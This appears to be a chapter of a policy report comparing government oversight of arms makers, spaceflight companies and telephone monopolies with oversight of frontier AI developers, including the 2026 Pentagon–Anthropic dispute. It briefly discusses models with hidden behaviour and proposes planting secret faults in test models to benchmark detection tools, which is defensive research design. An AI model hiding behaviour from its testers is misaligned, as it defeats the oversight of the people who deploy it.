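A company that handles classified information needs a security clearance for its premises and its staff, and officials check whether foreigners own or influence it. Officials can also read its accounts. When only one company can supply a weapon, there is no market price, so the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires the company to hand over its cost figures and certify them. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1965, checks the company's claims, and the Pentagon can refuse to pay for items such as lobbying and entertainment. Few regulators have this much access to a company's business. But the auditors look for money that the government should not have paid, so a company could pass every audit while making a dangerous product.

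Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, a company generally needs a licence from the State Department to export a weapon. Showing the technical drawings to a foreign employee in the US also counts as an export. Because of these controls, the White House treats the federal government as effectively the industry's only source of demand, even though American companies sell weapons all over the world.

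### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Under a cost-plus contract, it pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. Suppose both sides expect a new radar to cost $100 million. The table compares a fixed price of $110 million with a cost-plus contract that carries a fee of $8 million. The last column shows an incentive contract, in which the two sides agree a target price of $110 million and split any saving or overrun equally.

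| Actual cost | Fixed price | Cost-plus | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | Government pays $110m; company gains $20m | Government pays $98m; company gains $8m | Government pays $105m; company gains $15m |
| $100 million | Government pays $110m; company gains $10m | Government pays $108m; company gains $8m | Government pays $110m; company gains $10m |
| $130 million | Government pays $110m; company loses $20m | Government pays $138m; company gains $8m | Government pays $125m; company loses $5m |

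If the company could save $10 million by spending $1 million on a better production method, a fixed price would let it keep the net $9 million. Under a cost-plus contract, it would neither profit from the saving nor lose money by letting costs rise. US law at least forbids fees that rise in proportion to actual costs, which would reward waste.

Fixed prices work badly when nobody knows what a job will cost. A cautious company will turn down the radar contract or ask for far more than $110 million to cover the risk, while a reckless one will bid low and count on renegotiating once the government cannot easily switch to another supplier.

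The Pentagon has repeatedly switched between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favoured fixed prices to stop overruns, but companies underbid and the overruns continued. The Nixon administration preferred cost-plus contracts, and the Reagan administration went back to fixed prices. In 1988 Congress responded to more overruns by barring fixed-price contracts above $10 million unless the work was low-risk. Officials have nevertheless preferred fixed prices since the 1990s.

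Firms can underbid for cost-plus contracts too. In 1982 a Northrop subsidiary won a contract to run support services at Fort Eustis, an army base in Virginia, by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees. Mullins reports that the work ended up costing $600,000 more than it would have with those employees. By then the base had let them go, so the government could not compete for the next contract.

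Most government purchases of AI avoid this choice, because developers have already paid to build the models. But the law on cost figures exempts ordinary commercial products, so an agency that buys access to a model at the commercial price gets no right to inspect the developer's accounts. The agency would face the same choice if it commissioned a model that no other customer wanted.

### Why a sole buyer can be weak

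Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. In theory, the buyer has bargaining power because the sellers have nowhere else to go. The Pentagon can demand a lower price after a company has built a factory that is useful only for defence work, and companies that foresee this may decline to invest, which is known as the hold-up problem. The White House suggests that the government pays for research and uses cost-based contracts partly to reassure suppliers that it will not exploit them.

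The company can exploit the government in the same way. Once only one or two companies can make a weapon, the Pentagon cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers. In 1989 the top four companies held 97% of the fighter aircraft business and 99% of the nuclear submarine business. Today the Pentagon awards only about half of its contract money through competition, and many of those competitions attract a single bidder.

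Lockheed showed how far this dependence could go. In 1965 it underbid Boeing for the C-5A, a giant transport aircraft, under a contract that set price terms for both development and production before anyone had built one. In 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, an air force cost analyst, told a congressional committee that the overrun could reach $2 billion, and the air force later abolished his job. Early in 1971 Lockheed accepted a loss of about $200 million on the aircraft. That February Rolls-Royce, which was making the engines for Lockheed's new civilian airliner, went bankrupt, and Lockheed's banks would not lend more without a government guarantee.

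In 1971 Lockheed was the country's largest defence contractor and made the missiles for the navy's submarines. Critics in Congress objected that taxpayers should not rescue a company from its own mistakes. That August Congress approved guarantees for up to $250 million in loans to Lockheed, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate. A board that included the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve supervised the arrangement, and Lockheed could not pay dividends while it lasted. Lockheed repaid the loans and the government earned about $30 million in fees, but the rescue gave every large contractor reason to think that the government might not let it fail.

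### The Last Supper

By 1993 the Cold War was over and the defence budget was shrinking. Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to dinner at the Pentagon. Perry showed them a chart listing more companies than the budget could support and encouraged them to merge. The Pentagon would not choose which companies survived, but it would reimburse some restructuring costs. Norm Augustine, who ran the arms maker Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper. Two years later Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed.

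The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence has fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s, according to the Defense Department's 2022 report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*. A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires other companies for parts of the work. The five are Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The government eventually decided that contractors had merged enough, and in 1998 it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

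Many commentators blame the 1993 dinner for the loss of competition, spare capacity and contact with Silicon Valley. Mullins, a former adviser to a deputy defense secretary, thinks they are wrong because the industry had been shrinking since long before then. In 1981 the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had helped American shipyards compete with foreign ones. Commercial orders collapsed, and by 1985 the military accounted for 93% of the shipyards' work. A 1989 study estimated that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 in five years, while military spending was high. In 1992 a Pentagon official had already told executives that mergers were inevitable.

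Mullins also cites two statistical studies. Nayantara Hensel found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval. This evidence makes it hard to treat the dinner as the main cause, but Mullins accepts that official encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some escape antitrust challenges they deserved.

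The results are less disputed. The 2022 report found that the number of companies making tactical missiles had fallen from 13 to three, and the number making fixed-wing military aircraft from eight to three. It recommended closer scrutiny of mergers and more effort to attract new companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon secure rights to technical data, because without those rights only the original manufacturer can maintain or upgrade a weapon.

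The White House assessment is at least as critical. Before the dinner, about two-thirds of spending on major weapons went to companies that also served civilian markets, and about 5% went to pure defence specialists. Specialists now get 60%, while commercial companies outside aerospace get 9%. Between the 2000s and the 2010s, arms companies came to spend more on dividends and share buybacks than on research and new capacity. Major weapons programmes now take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable system. A recent executive order bars large contractors from buying back shares or paying dividends at the expense of production.

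The White House proposes simpler purchasing rules, longer commitments and loans that attract private investors as remedies. Mullins doubts that simpler rules will do much, because Congress passed a major simplification in 1994 and the Pentagon still struggles to buy new technology. The government also cut the staff who could have made the reforms work. The Pentagon's purchasing workforce halved between 1989 and 1999, and from 2001 to 2015 it grew by 21% while the value of contracts grew by 43%. An agency without people who understand AI models would have the same trouble buying them, whatever its rules.

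### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began with several AI suppliers, taking on Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI together in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its Claude models were already used for national security work, and the company had received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

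Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "all lawful uses" wording into every contract for AI services.

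On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

The Pentagon routinely uses the Defense Production Act to give its orders for weapons and parts priority. The Act also lets officials lend money or make purchases to expand production, as they have recently done for critical minerals. They can demand information too, as President Biden did in 2023 when he used the Act to make AI developers report their safety tests. It is much less clear that the government can use the Act to make a company supply a product on terms the company has rejected. Federal regulations let a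 company refuse a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms, and the government could have answered that the company had already changed them for military customers. No court has settled the point, because Hegseth chose his other threat instead of invoking the Act.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

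OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the independent direction of autonomous weapons, largely by reference to existing law and policy. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders had little chance to compare the companies' terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records The Intercept had sued to obtain, which covered all four developers.

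Arms makers do not normally reserve a say in how the military uses their weapons. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a "veto" over operations, and Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company had suggested that officials could call Anthropic in real time to request exceptions. That would be a poor arrangement in a war. But manufacturers do set operating limits for equipment that is unreliable outside them, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly for that reason. Its objection to surveillance was more political. Congress could settle the surveillance question for every supplier, so that the answer didn't depend on which company the Pentagon hired.

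### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on most of the claims. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. No law allowed Hegseth to order the wider boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

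The government's technical case had also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not access it or see what users typed. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that officials had praised the company for two years, and that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

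The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion, giving more weight to military decisions during an active conflict than to one company's finances. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, according to Reuters's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

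The two judges in the majority had a reasonable worry, since testers may miss behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model, but this is equally true of models from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic differed only in whether officials trusted it, and the courts disagreed about whether officials could act on distrust that grew out of a public argument.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes other businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit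 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that Pentagon officials were close to finishing the move of these workloads to other suppliers. If they finished by October, replacing Claude took about seven months, far less than the many years it would take to replace a submarine builder. Competition among AI developers gave the Pentagon alternatives that it lacks for many weapons.

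While one arm of the government was excluding Anthropic as a security risk, others were seeking its help with security. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its hacking model Mythos, and press reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model.

### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected the government to gain control over frontier developers without buying them. They argued that officials could meet most national-security goals through regulation and other policy levers, with far less disruption than full nationalisation. The government has used such levers on arms makers for decades. The table compares how it has used some of them on arms makers and frontier AI developers.

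| Lever | Arms makers | Frontier developers, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Detailed specifications | "Any lawful use" clause in Pentagon contracts |
| Security clearance | Routine for secret work | Anthropic's clearance took 18 months |
| Inspection | Cost audits and checks in factories | Pentagon tests of models before military use |
| Export control | Licences for foreign sales | Order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
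| Priority orders | Routine under the Defense Production Act | Threatened in February 2026 but not used |
| Exclusion | Bans for fraud or security risks | Anthropic, from March 2026 |
| Finance or shares | Lockheed's loan guarantee | Preliminary talks about government stakes |

Government involvement in a private firm can come close to ownership. In 2025 the Pentagon lent $150 million to MP Materials, which produces rare earths for magnets, and bought $400 million of nonvoting shares in the company. It also promised to buy the company's output. An AI developer with a similar deal would remain legally private but would find it difficult to defy the government as its investor and customer.

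Events in 2026 have supported Cheng and Katzke's expectation that the government would use these levers before trying to own the companies. Their case for soft nationalization also depends on officials using the levers to meet a security goal, and in California Judge Lin found that officials had used one to punish a critic. Detailed procedures protect contractors when the government wants to ban them from its work, but Anthropic learned of the President's decision from a social media post.

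### How much a customer can control

In 2024 Lockheed Martin got 73% of its revenue from the US government and most of the rest from foreign governments, whose purchases need American approval. Frontier developers depend far less on the state. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The Pentagon's full $200 million, spread evenly over two years, would have been less than 1% of that. Anthropic could therefore afford to refuse a condition that an arms maker would almost have to accept.

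Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that risk came from the boycott, which would have forced military contractors to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The Pentagon's leverage came from trying to control what other companies bought, which Judge Lin held it had no legal power to do.

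Such threats may also drive suppliers away. By the late 1980s, IBM and other companies with many civilian customers had stopped competing for some Pentagon contracts because the business was too risky. The White House now wants more commercial companies to sell to the military. A developer that earns 1% of its revenue from the military will hesitate to sell to it if a contract dispute can endanger the rest.

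Directing how a model is used is also different from overseeing its safety. Still, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it tasks like those it will face and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, so they are more independent than a developer's own evaluations.

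But the testers are checking whether the model suits the Pentagon's purposes, which can conflict with public safety. The military may want a model that is good at hacking, while a regulator would want to know whether criminals could use the same ability. Customers also tend to complain about safeguards that get in their way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked to remove the obstacle. The agency had a legitimate need, but someone also has to consider what a less trustworthy user could do with the same answers.

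A government that buys a finished model learns little about what happened during its training. It could ask the developer for that information or make an outside safety audit a condition of purchase. Government buyers already set similar conditions for computer security, and in June 2025 Claude met the strictest federal standards for cloud services that handle unclassified data. But a developer that didn't want government contracts could ignore such conditions.

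## Satellites and commercial spaceflight: public goals through mixed companies and fixed prices

In his May 1961 speech proposing a Moon landing, President Kennedy also asked Congress to speed up work on a worldwide system of communications satellites. The government paid for all of Apollo, but for the satellites Congress chartered a private company with public duties. Since 2006 NASA has used another public-private arrangement, in which it pays companies fixed prices for flights to the International Space Station and the companies also invest their own money. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses private launches.

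### Comsat

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, the telephone company that handled almost all calls from the US to other countries, told regulators that it wanted to build a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why officials disliked the idea. Most traffic ran between the US and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries, where the US was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. AT&T was also working on satellites in medium orbits. These move across the sky, so a system needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. The Defense Department preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because soldiers could use simpler and perhaps portable equipment.

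The State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership, Justice because it feared a monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership, which it expected to be quicker. Congress compromised in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a for-profit company that would not be a government agency. Telephone companies and other carriers could own up to half of the voting shares and elect six of the fifteen directors. Other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not choose all six of the carriers' directors.

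Because Comsat had public duties, the Federal Communications Commission had a great deal of power over it. The commission approved the technical design of the system, made sure that Comsat bought equipment competitively, and guaranteed every authorised carrier access on fair terms. After the first share sale, Comsat needed the commission's permission to issue more shares or borrow money. If the Secretary of State advised that the national interest required service to a particular country, the commission had to start proceedings to make Comsat provide it.

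No US agency has that range of powers over a frontier developer. Investors accepted such powers over Comsat, whose first share sale raised $200 million. But the government owned every American rocket that could reach orbit, so AT&T could not have built its system without the government's help. Today's AI developers already have data centres and hundreds of millions of users, so Congress would be imposing duties on working businesses rather than offering investors a new one, as it did in 1962.

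Comsat's special status outlasted its purpose. In 1999 a U.S. Senate committee reported that the old ownership rules were hindering competition because they limited Comsat's access to capital, while its competitors faced no such limits. Congress repealed the rules in 2000.

### Intelsat and the proposal to copy it

Comsat needed foreign partners because other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. In 1964 the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the satellites while Comsat managed them. Members put up capital, paid to use the system, shared the returns and got free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

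Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The US started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could not block them indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

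The US obtained these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the US vote at 40%, and Comsat's management role ended by 1979. National and regional satellites, and later fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

In a 2025 paper, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. The paper argues that such a project is possible, without arguing that it is desirable. A follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively supports the idea and includes a draft treaty.

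| | Intelsat in 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | US, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea |
| US share of votes | 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5% | 52% |
| Basis for votes | Expected use | Investment |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5% from others | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders |
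| Who builds it | Companies that win contracts | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Competing systems | Members could not set up regional ones | Members ban frontier training outside the project |

Major decisions would include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The eight founders other than the US would hold 15% of the shares between them, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, but companies would get no votes.

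That last rule could give the US more power than its 52% share suggests. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were left out of the count, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then reach two thirds alone, restrained only by the need for six of the nine founders to agree. Forethought adds physical safeguards for this reason. Half of the computing would be outside the US, the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model weights without two thirds of the founders.

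The follow-up warns that such a project could bring more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private companies. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected, in a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, that a project with many members could hardly stop its technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to defeat the idea. The reply was that limited membership, strict security for contractors and splitting the encrypted weights would help, and that some spread might be good because it would reduce concentrations of power. These precautions are sensible, but they remove part of what made Intelsat attractive, since European countries joined largely to get access to American technology.

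A bigger difficulty is that the project would have to stop work already under way, whereas Intelsat had no existing satellite networks to close down. Under the draft treaty, members could not allow anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval. Congress, which has yet to pass any law on frontier AI, would have to tell the leading American developers to stop their most important work unless they did it for the project or with its permission. Congress would also have to find the money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and 52% of that is $520 billion.

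### NASA pays by milestone

NASA began looking for a new way to supply the space station in 2006, as it prepared to retire the space shuttle. Under its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, it described the cargo it needed to move and let companies design the vehicles. It agreed milestones with each company and paid a fixed sum for each milestone completed. Some were technical, such as a design review or a test flight, and others were financial, such as raising a certain amount from private investors. The companies kept what they built and could sell flights to other customers.

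NASA first chose SpaceX, then four years old, and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended their agreement in 2007, having paid about $32 million of a possible $207 million. NASA replaced the company with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in 2013. NASA then bought regular deliveries, which have brought more than 100 tons of cargo, according to *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs*.

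Having two suppliers helped but did not guarantee deliveries. Orbital's rocket exploded in October 2014 and SpaceX's broke up in June 2015. For more than five months neither company could fly, and the station relied on Russian and Japanese cargo ships.

The programme is best known for its savings. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, plus $90 million on a smaller predecessor that contributed to it, and NASA verified both figures. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used a computer model to estimate what the rocket would have cost under different approaches.

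| Estimate, in 2010 dollars | Older NASA method | Commercial method |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, with one flight | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, with two test flights | $1,383 million | $443 million |

NASA's corrected estimate is that the older method would have cost roughly three and a half times what SpaceX spent. The common claim that it would have cost ten times as much comes from the first row, which NASA estimated before its staff visited SpaceX and corrected the inputs, partly because the rocket reused more existing hardware than they had assumed. The corrections cut the estimate for the older method by about two thirds.

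Even the revised figures are not quite comparable, because the commercial estimate left out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs. Those items account for $483 million of the $939 million gap. NASA did no detailed study of why SpaceX spent so little. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its efficient use of facilities and doing work in-house instead of paying subcontractors' overheads and profits.

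The saving was substantial by any of these figures, but some of it may have come from reduced government oversight. Oversight was the most heavily weighted difference between the two methods in the revised model, which assumed oversight under the cost-plus contract and none under the fixed-price one. A government that wants to learn what happens inside an AI company should not expect to save as much.

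### Boeing, SpaceX and the missing second supplier

In 2014 NASA used fixed prices again, this time for carrying astronauts, and awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion. NASA had been buying seats from Russia since the shuttle's last flight in 2011, at prices that eventually reached $90 million each. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020 and by late September 2026 was about to launch its thirteenth operational flight for NASA, according to *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (Smith, 2026).

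Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the International Space Station on its first uncrewed test in 2019. It carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Thrusters failed and helium leaked on the way, so NASA brought the capsule home empty. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station for more than nine months before a SpaceX capsule brought them back. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that another uncrewed flight could launch as early as December 2026, but that the next crew will have to wait until 2028.

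The contract protected taxpayers from most of the extra cost, and Boeing has recorded losses of more than $2 billion on Starliner. But the contract did less to ensure that NASA noticed problems early. In February 2026 NASA put Starliner's crew flight test in its most serious class of mishap. According to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, the problems dated from the programme's inception and included NASA's contract management and approach to oversight.

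In 2019 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the contract's fixed prices, partly to keep the company as a second supplier.

At first, NASA's purchases increased competition. Before SpaceX, a joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed Martin launched nearly all large American military satellites. By 2024 SpaceX was making just over half of the world's orbital launches. That year Northrop Grumman, which had bought Orbital, began launching Cygnus on SpaceX's rockets, so NASA's second cargo supplier came to depend on its first. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to withdraw Dragon from service. Musk backed down within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft that could carry a crew to the station.

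NASA still wants a second crew supplier, and in September 2026 it announced plans to buy a fifth and sixth Starliner flight. The government might not have to wait as long for a second supplier of AI models, since within months the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude on classified systems. But specialised equipment or a secure data centre could leave it as dependent on one company as NASA is on SpaceX.

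### What milestones could buy in AI

Paying by milestone, like running an Apollo-style project, suits work whose results the buyer can test, such as building a secure data centre for model weights. The government could pay one instalment when outside experts approve the design and another when the building passes inspection. It could hold back the largest instalment until professional attackers have spent six months trying and failing to copy a dummy set of weights.

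Some safety research would also fit. If the government wanted a tool for finding hidden behaviour in models, it could train a set of test models, plant a secret fault in some of them, and pay any team whose tool found an agreed share of the faults without too many false alarms. The testers would need to keep changing the faults, or teams would build tools that worked only on the test. More basic research is a poor fit because nobody can write the milestones before knowing what the researchers will discover.

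Private investment would depend on customers other than the government. SpaceX put its own money into Falcon 9 because the rocket could also launch commercial satellites. AI companies and banks might rent space in a secure data centre, but a tool that finds faults in models could have few buyers unless regulators or insurers required its use. If it had few buyers, the government would have to pay more of the cost.

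Contracts would give the government no power over companies that did not bid, however well it wrote them. NASA can refuse to put its astronauts on a spacecraft it considers unsafe, as it did with Starliner, but it cannot refuse on behalf of other passengers. In September 2024 SpaceX flew four people on a private mission, Polaris Dawn, and two of them made the first commercial spacewalk, in a new type of suit. No federal agency had to approve the suits or the spacewalk. Similarly, a frontier developer that ignored a government safety programme could still train and release any model that the law allowed.

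### Licensing launches

Private companies need permission to launch, under a licensing system Congress set up in 1984. The Office of Commercial Space Transportation has run it from within the FAA since 1995. Anderson-Samways and colleagues identified the office as particularly relevant to AI regulation and knew of no study that had applied its experience to advanced AI.

The office's main job is to protect people and property that have nothing to do with the launch. A company must show that expected public casualties are no more than 0.0001 per launch, or one death or serious injury per 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million risk. The rules set the level of safety and leave companies some choice about how to reach it. Every operator had to move to this system by March 2026, and one licence can now cover several versions of a vehicle and more than one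 launch site, according to the FAA.

This approach is appealing for AI because the regulator doesn't have to choose a design. But engineers can calculate where debris from an exploding rocket is likely to fall, while nobody has a comparable method for estimating how many people a new AI model will injure. A law that set a numerical limit would therefore give developers a target they couldn't reliably show they had met.

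A limit on the risk of each launch also doesn't limit the total risk. *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026) describes a new federal policy that projects more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and potentially 10,000 licensed launches by 2035. If 10,000 launches all reached the limit, the rules would allow one expected casualty. The same problem is much larger in AI, because a model that seriously harms one user in a million would harm hundreds of people if it had hundreds of millions of users.

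In November 2026 the FAA proposed changing how companies show that they have guarded against accidents with many casualties, and the public can comment until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). In its 2026 forecast, the FAA notes that the law also directs its parent department to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches. That duty could conflict with the office's responsibility for safety. Davies and Smakman warned about combining these two duties in their study of British regulators.

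Companies must also be able to pay for damage to outsiders, usually through insurance, up to a maximum probable loss that the FAA calculates. The government covers damage above that amount, up to a much higher ceiling. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that Congress was extending this arrangement to September 2028. A similar rule for AI would give developers a financial reason to be careful, but someone would first have to estimate the probable loss, which would be difficult for a model that could help criminals attack software used worldwide.

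### The learning period for passengers

Passengers get much less protection than people on the ground. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA for eight years from making most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. Congress has extended this "learning period" several times, and it now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

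The purpose was to let a new industry develop with fewer rules. Supporters feared that regulators would fix standards before anyone knew which designs were safest. Operators must tell everyone aboard about the risks in writing, so passengers can decide for themselves. The FAA can regulate the crew, because a pilot who loses control endangers people below. It can also restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so.

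No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial spaceflight, but a pilot died in 2014 when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight. Crash investigators found that FAA managers had filtered the questions their engineers wanted to ask the builder, partly because some seemed to go beyond public safety. An agency that is allowed to protect only some people can learn less about the whole vehicle.

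After more than twenty years, the industry has still not agreed on adequate standards of its own. RAND, which the FAA had hired for an independent assessment required by Congress, found in 2023 that much work remained and recommended letting the learning period expire. The FAA told Congress that year that both it and the industry were ready for a new system. Industry advisers disagreed, and in 2025 an FAA-convened committee found no urgent need for one because the industry was still at an early stage. There have been few flights to learn from, which supports the committee's view but also means that the industry's good record proves little. The FAA has admitted that its indicators of readiness have no measurable thresholds, so the industry can keep asking for more time.

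Some people want a similar period for AI. Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a "learning period" in 2024, and in May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that ban from the bill. For spaceflight, Congress suspended only the rules protecting people who had agreed to take the risk, and kept strict limits on danger to everyone else. The same arrangement for AI might let informed adults use an experimental model that could give them poor advice. The developer would still have to protect hospitals from criminals who use the model to attack their computers, because the patients never agreed to that risk.

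The two groups are also harder to separate in AI. A rocket's passengers are physically separate from the public, but a user who asks a model to find security holes may be fixing the software or preparing to attack it. A developer could not easily turn off safeguards for consenting users without also turning them off for people who intend to harm others.

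## Telephones and the internet: regulated monopoly, antitrust and light rules

Opponents of a new AI regulator cite the internet more often than spaceflight. In the 1990s the US government left the internet's growth to private companies and wrote few special rules for them, and American companies came to lead the world. But most households first went online over telephone lines, which governments had regulated strictly for decades. AT&T, whose satellite plans had led Congress to create Comsat, owned most of those lines until 1984.

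### The telephone bargain

When Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of new telephone companies opened. Many did not connect to Bell's network, so a shop might need two telephones to hear from all its customers. Theodore Vail, who became president of AT&T in 1907, argued that the country needed a single connected system and that AT&T should accept public regulation in exchange for running it. By the mid-1930s, state commissions controlled local telephone prices, and the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controlled interstate ones.

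Under this bargain, AT&T's local companies had their territories largely to themselves. In return they had to serve anyone there who asked, at prices the regulators approved. Regulators worked out how much a company could collect each year with a formula:

*allowed revenue = running costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)*

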